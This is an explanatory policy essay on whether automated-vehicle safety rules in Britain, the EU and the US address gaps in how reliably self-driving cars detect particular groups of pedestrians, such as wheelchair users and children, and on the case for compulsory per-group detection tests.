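The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making AVs at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and making roads in Great Britain safer overall. A fleet could achieve both while making the roads more dangerous for a small group, and the Act's section on the principles does not mention fairness between road users. The government cannot authorise any vehicle as self-driving under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the principles.

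The government promised a principle on equality and fairness in notes published with the bill, according to the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS, 2024). The draft in the Department for Transport's June consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), has no principle by that name but divides the idea between two others. Principle 6 is that AVs should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Principle 7, which mentions children, older adults and disabled people, is that AVs should interact safely with everyone, especially those most at risk in a collision.

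In Principle 6, a "group of road users" could mean only pedestrians or cyclists, or it could include Black pedestrians and pedestrians in wheelchairs. The principle bans only increases in risk. The imaginary fleet that cut injuries from 100 to 10 in one group and from 200 to 40 in another would probably comply because neither group's risk increased, even though the second group's risk relative to the first group's doubled.

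Principle 10 covers evidence that compares AVs with human drivers or uses data on human driving. The data should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This would exclude drivers who illegally fail to stop at a crossing, but not those who lawfully show less courtesy to some pedestrians than to others. The principle does not require the pedestrians in the data to be representative.

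The Department for Transport decided against setting a numerical safety target. It argues that early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, that police collision records are unreliable in some areas, and that crash figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a car. These are good reasons not to rely on crash counts, but they don't apply to tests of how far away a car detects a child, which a company can run before the car carries passengers.

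A companion document, also titled *Automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026), summarises 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Of the 59 respondents who answered the question about a principle on equality and fairness, 85% wanted one. Opponents argued that fairness was irrelevant to road safety, or that draft UN rules already dealt with it. Several wanted incident reports to record the protected characteristics of the people involved, and a few wanted to measure how well cars detect different kinds of road user. The department lists no response from a disability group, so disabled people, who have the most at stake, may have had little influence on the draft.

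The consultation closed on 9 September. The government plans to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). The Department for Transport expects the wider rules to be in place in the second half of that year. The Act also requires the government to report annually on how AVs perform. The government could break those results down by group, but the department has not yet decided what to measure.

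### Does the Equality Act cover a car's software?

The Equality Act 2010, Britain's main discrimination law, probably gives a pedestrian no claim against the company that wrote a car's software. The Act bans discrimination in particular settings, such as employment, education and services to the public. Unlike a passenger who books a robotaxi, a pedestrian in front of it is not using a service and has no other relationship with the company. No court appears to have decided the point.

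Children are the group for which researchers have the best evidence of a detection gap, but the Act's rules on services and public functions do not protect people under 18 from age discrimination. Children therefore could not use those rules to complain about the gap, even if the rules covered pedestrians.

The Act has more influence through the regulator, because its public sector equality duty requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had declined to disclose its training data, citing commercial confidentiality, but the court held that the duty still applied. By the same reasoning, a minister who authorised an AV without asking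 how well it detects disabled people could face a legal challenge. A successful challenge would force the government to reconsider, but would not compensate anyone.

### What an injured pedestrian can claim in Britain

Compensation should become simpler once the new system is running. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, people injured by a car that is driving itself do not have to prove that anyone was at fault (McCormick, 2022, *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report*). The car's insurer pays them directly. But the Act covers only vehicles that the government has listed as automated, and by June 2026 it had listed none (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026). Someone hit by one of the cars now carrying passengers in London would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim, normally against the driver, whose insurer would pay.

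A wheelchair user who makes a no-fault claim does not have to prove that the detector missed them, so a court may never examine the detector. The insurer can try to recover its money from the manufacturer, but the two may settle privately, and neither has much reason to look for a pattern across many victims.

Even an investigator may lack the evidence to find algorithmic bias. In 2022 the Law Commissions noted that the crash recorders then becoming compulsory in new EU cars would not register a collision with something as light as a pedestrian. UN rules on automated lane keeping required cars to record any collision they detected, but did not specify which collisions the cars had to detect. A study for the British Standards Institution recommended that AVs also record what they had detected, how they had classified it and how they expected it to move.

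### Who decides in London?

Transport for London (TfL) licenses the city's taxis and minicabs but has less power over driverless services. The national government grants permits for these services, but only with TfL's agreement. The London Assembly's *Robocabs in London* (2026) calls TfL's role that of a "consenting authority". TfL has no say over tests that carry no passengers.

The London Assembly Transport Committee argued in October that the power to issue permits should pass to Transport for London (TfL). Until then, it wants TfL to make its consent conditional on clear plans for accessibility, passenger safety and data sharing. The committee found that the cars on trial in London were not wheelchair accessible, and that companies proposed to run them with no driver to help older or disabled passengers. It was also not convinced that safety results from American cities would hold on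 London's streets.

Disabled campaigners have raised issues of both detection and access. *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* (Giles, August 2026) quoted Joseph Wilk, an artist and programmer, as saying that cars' software often mistakes wheelchairs for bicycles, though he gave no figures. A car that made this mistake would still detect something to brake for, but might predict that it would move like a bicycle. Rensa Gaunt of the campaign group Inclusion London worried that passengers would lose drivers' help with ramps and luggage. She also called it an "exciting prospect" that driverless taxis could not refuse guide dogs, as some drivers illegally do.

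The companies' published answers are mostly about passengers. Waymo, for instance, has described rides with British safety and accessibility experts, and companies promote the cars' benefits for blind people. Giles reports no reply from any company about how reliably its cars detect wheelchair users on the road. Transport for London (TfL) could address the objection by making companies disclose this as a condition of consent, if its consent power extends that far. By early September, TfL had not published its guidance for applicants.

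### The European Union and the United Nations

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training and test data for biases that could endanger people or lead to discrimination. Such checks could expose a detection gap, but the requirement does not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates mainly through older, separate laws. The European Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Until it does, carmakers have no duty under the Act to test for bias.

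Those older laws rely on type approval, in which an authority checks a model before the manufacturer can sell it. A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles requires safety evidence and tests, as well as reports of serious incidents after approval. Like the German rule, it prohibits programming a car to weigh people by their personal characteristics when a crash is unavoidable. This rules out a deliberate preference for young people, but it doesn't prohibit a detector that finds them less often than older people.

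Data protection law adds little. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation mentions discriminatory effects only in its recitals, as Berendt points out. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties on their own.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will strengthen injured people's claims against manufacturers. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The victim must still show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but does not have to prove negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a pedestrian in a wheelchair could reasonably argue that this includes being detected by the vehicle.

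The newest international rules are a draft UN regulation on automated driving systems. The Department for Transport said in June that the regulation should come into force in early 2027 if adopted. It would require companies to manage safety throughout a vehicle's life, present a safety case and report on performance after launch. Their systems would have to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The department's outline does not mention separate results for different groups of pedestrians.

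Regulators could apply that standard to the average over all pedestrians, in which case good results for most adults could hide poor ones for wheelchair users. They could also apply it to each situation separately, since a careful driver brakes for a wheelchair user too. The second reading would require separate evidence for each group, even without a new rule on fairness.

### The United States

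American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard tests whether a car's software can drive. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, can investigate after sales begin and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. It could in principle treat a failure to detect wheelchair users as a defect. Its crash reports would be little help in finding such a defect because they do not record disability.

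One federal standard does deal with children. A rule that NHTSA adopted in 2024 would require new cars, by September 2029, to have automatic emergency braking that passes tests with adult and child dummies. As adopted, the rule calls for braking tests with adults both by day and in the dark, but tests with a child running out from behind parked cars only by day, although Li and colleagues found that detectors missed children most often at night.

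The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in early 2026, would require companies to prepare a safety case for their automated driving systems. The safety case could include results for different groups of people, but only if regulators asked for them.

States decide who may operate autonomous vehicles. In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles, and also from the Public Utilities Commission if it carries paying passengers. Other states require less. State permits do not appear to depend on how well a car detects different kinds of pedestrians.

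Federal civil rights law has the same weakness as the Equality Act. It protects people as workers, customers, passengers or users of publicly funded programmes. The Americans with Disabilities Act can help a wheelchair user who cannot board a robotaxi, but offers little to one the robotaxi fails to detect. A 2001 Supreme Court decision also prevents individuals from suing under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act over unintended racial disparities in federally funded programmes. An injured pedestrian would normally sue under state law for negligence or a defective product. Evidence of a detection gap could support the claim, but the pedestrian would first have to obtain it from the company.

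Moura argues that the burden of proof should not fall on the people most affected. The brief calls for audits by disabled people as well as outside experts, and for preventing bias before deployment instead of correcting it after someone has been hurt, which is when litigation begins.

### Which dummies do the tests use?

Consumer tests go further than most laws in covering children. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, uses adult and child dummies. In one test, a child dummy runs out from between parked cars. Some of the adult tests are run at night. The tests cover emergency braking in ordinary cars. They are voluntary, but carmakers care about the ratings because buyers can compare them.

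Standard test dummies represent different ages but otherwise vary little. Respondents told the Department for Transport that manufacturers do not test their systems on dummies with diverse behaviour or appearance. That overlooks age, but it fits the usual dummy, which stands upright, walks or runs, and wears plain clothes.

A pedestrian's clothing can greatly affect whether a car brakes. In 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published tests of how three cars responded in the dark to a dummy in different outfits. Two of the cars usually failed to brake when the dummy wore reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing, although the strips make a person easier for human drivers to see. Both cars hit the dummy in more than 80% of all runs, including some in which it wore ordinary clothes. A test without the strips would therefore have exposed their poor braking at night,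 but not the problem with reflective clothing. Cars could have a similar problem with wheelchairs, and a test without a wheelchair would not reveal it.

Voluntary technical standards mostly cover procedure. IEEE 7003, a standard on algorithmic bias from an international engineers' association, helps developers identify affected groups and document how they deal with bias. It sets no maximum miss rate for pedestrian detectors, so a company could follow it carefully and still release a car whose detector misses too many children.

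### Should tests for each group be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory bias tests is that only the company has the car, logs and test track needed to do them properly. Crash data would take billions of miles of driving to reveal a twofold difference between groups of pedestrians. Pedestrians cannot choose the software they encounter, and competitors do not share their results. The company also has little commercial reason to publish an unflattering result unless its competitors must do the same.

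Thin data is a weaker objection to detection tests than to crash statistics. Suppose a car's true miss rate for wheelchair users is 2% at a distance where it must start braking. To measure this to within one percentage point, a tester would need about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.01^2} \approx 750$$

different people. Finding 750 volunteers with varied wheelchairs takes effort, but far less than the 39 billion miles of driving needed to detect a doubled injury risk. Rarer groups, such as people who travel backwards in their chairs, would still be too small for a reliable percentage. For them, a regulator could require a set of specific scenarios that every car must handle.

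Cost is a more serious problem for small companies than for Waymo or Baidu. A shared database of scenarios like the one HORIBA MIRA proposed would spread the cost, though developers might tune their cars to the known scenarios. To prevent this, the regulator could keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly. Industry respondents told the Department for Transport that national requirements beyond the UN's would duplicate work. Including results for each group in the UN safety case would avoid this, but it would take longer to agree.

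Delaying AVs can lead to more deaths if they are safer than the drivers they replace. The Department for Transport uses this argument against setting a standard higher than that of a careful and competent driver, and BusinessLDN (2026), a business group, wants a clear route to market for AVs in London. If a test held back a fleet that would otherwise have driven 25 million miles, there would be about eight more pedestrian injury crashes, based on Waymo's crash rate and its own benchmark for human drivers. With the lower human benchmark derived from the insurers' study, there would be one or two more.

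That is a serious drawback, but tests on recorded images and closed tracks need not delay a launch, because a company can run them while preparing its other safety evidence. A regulator could also let a car with a modest gap in detection start at lower speeds, where late detection does less harm, and raise the limit once the company corrects the gap. The case for delay is strongest when a car fails to detect some people at all, because they would bear the danger of an early launch while most of the safety benefit would go to others.
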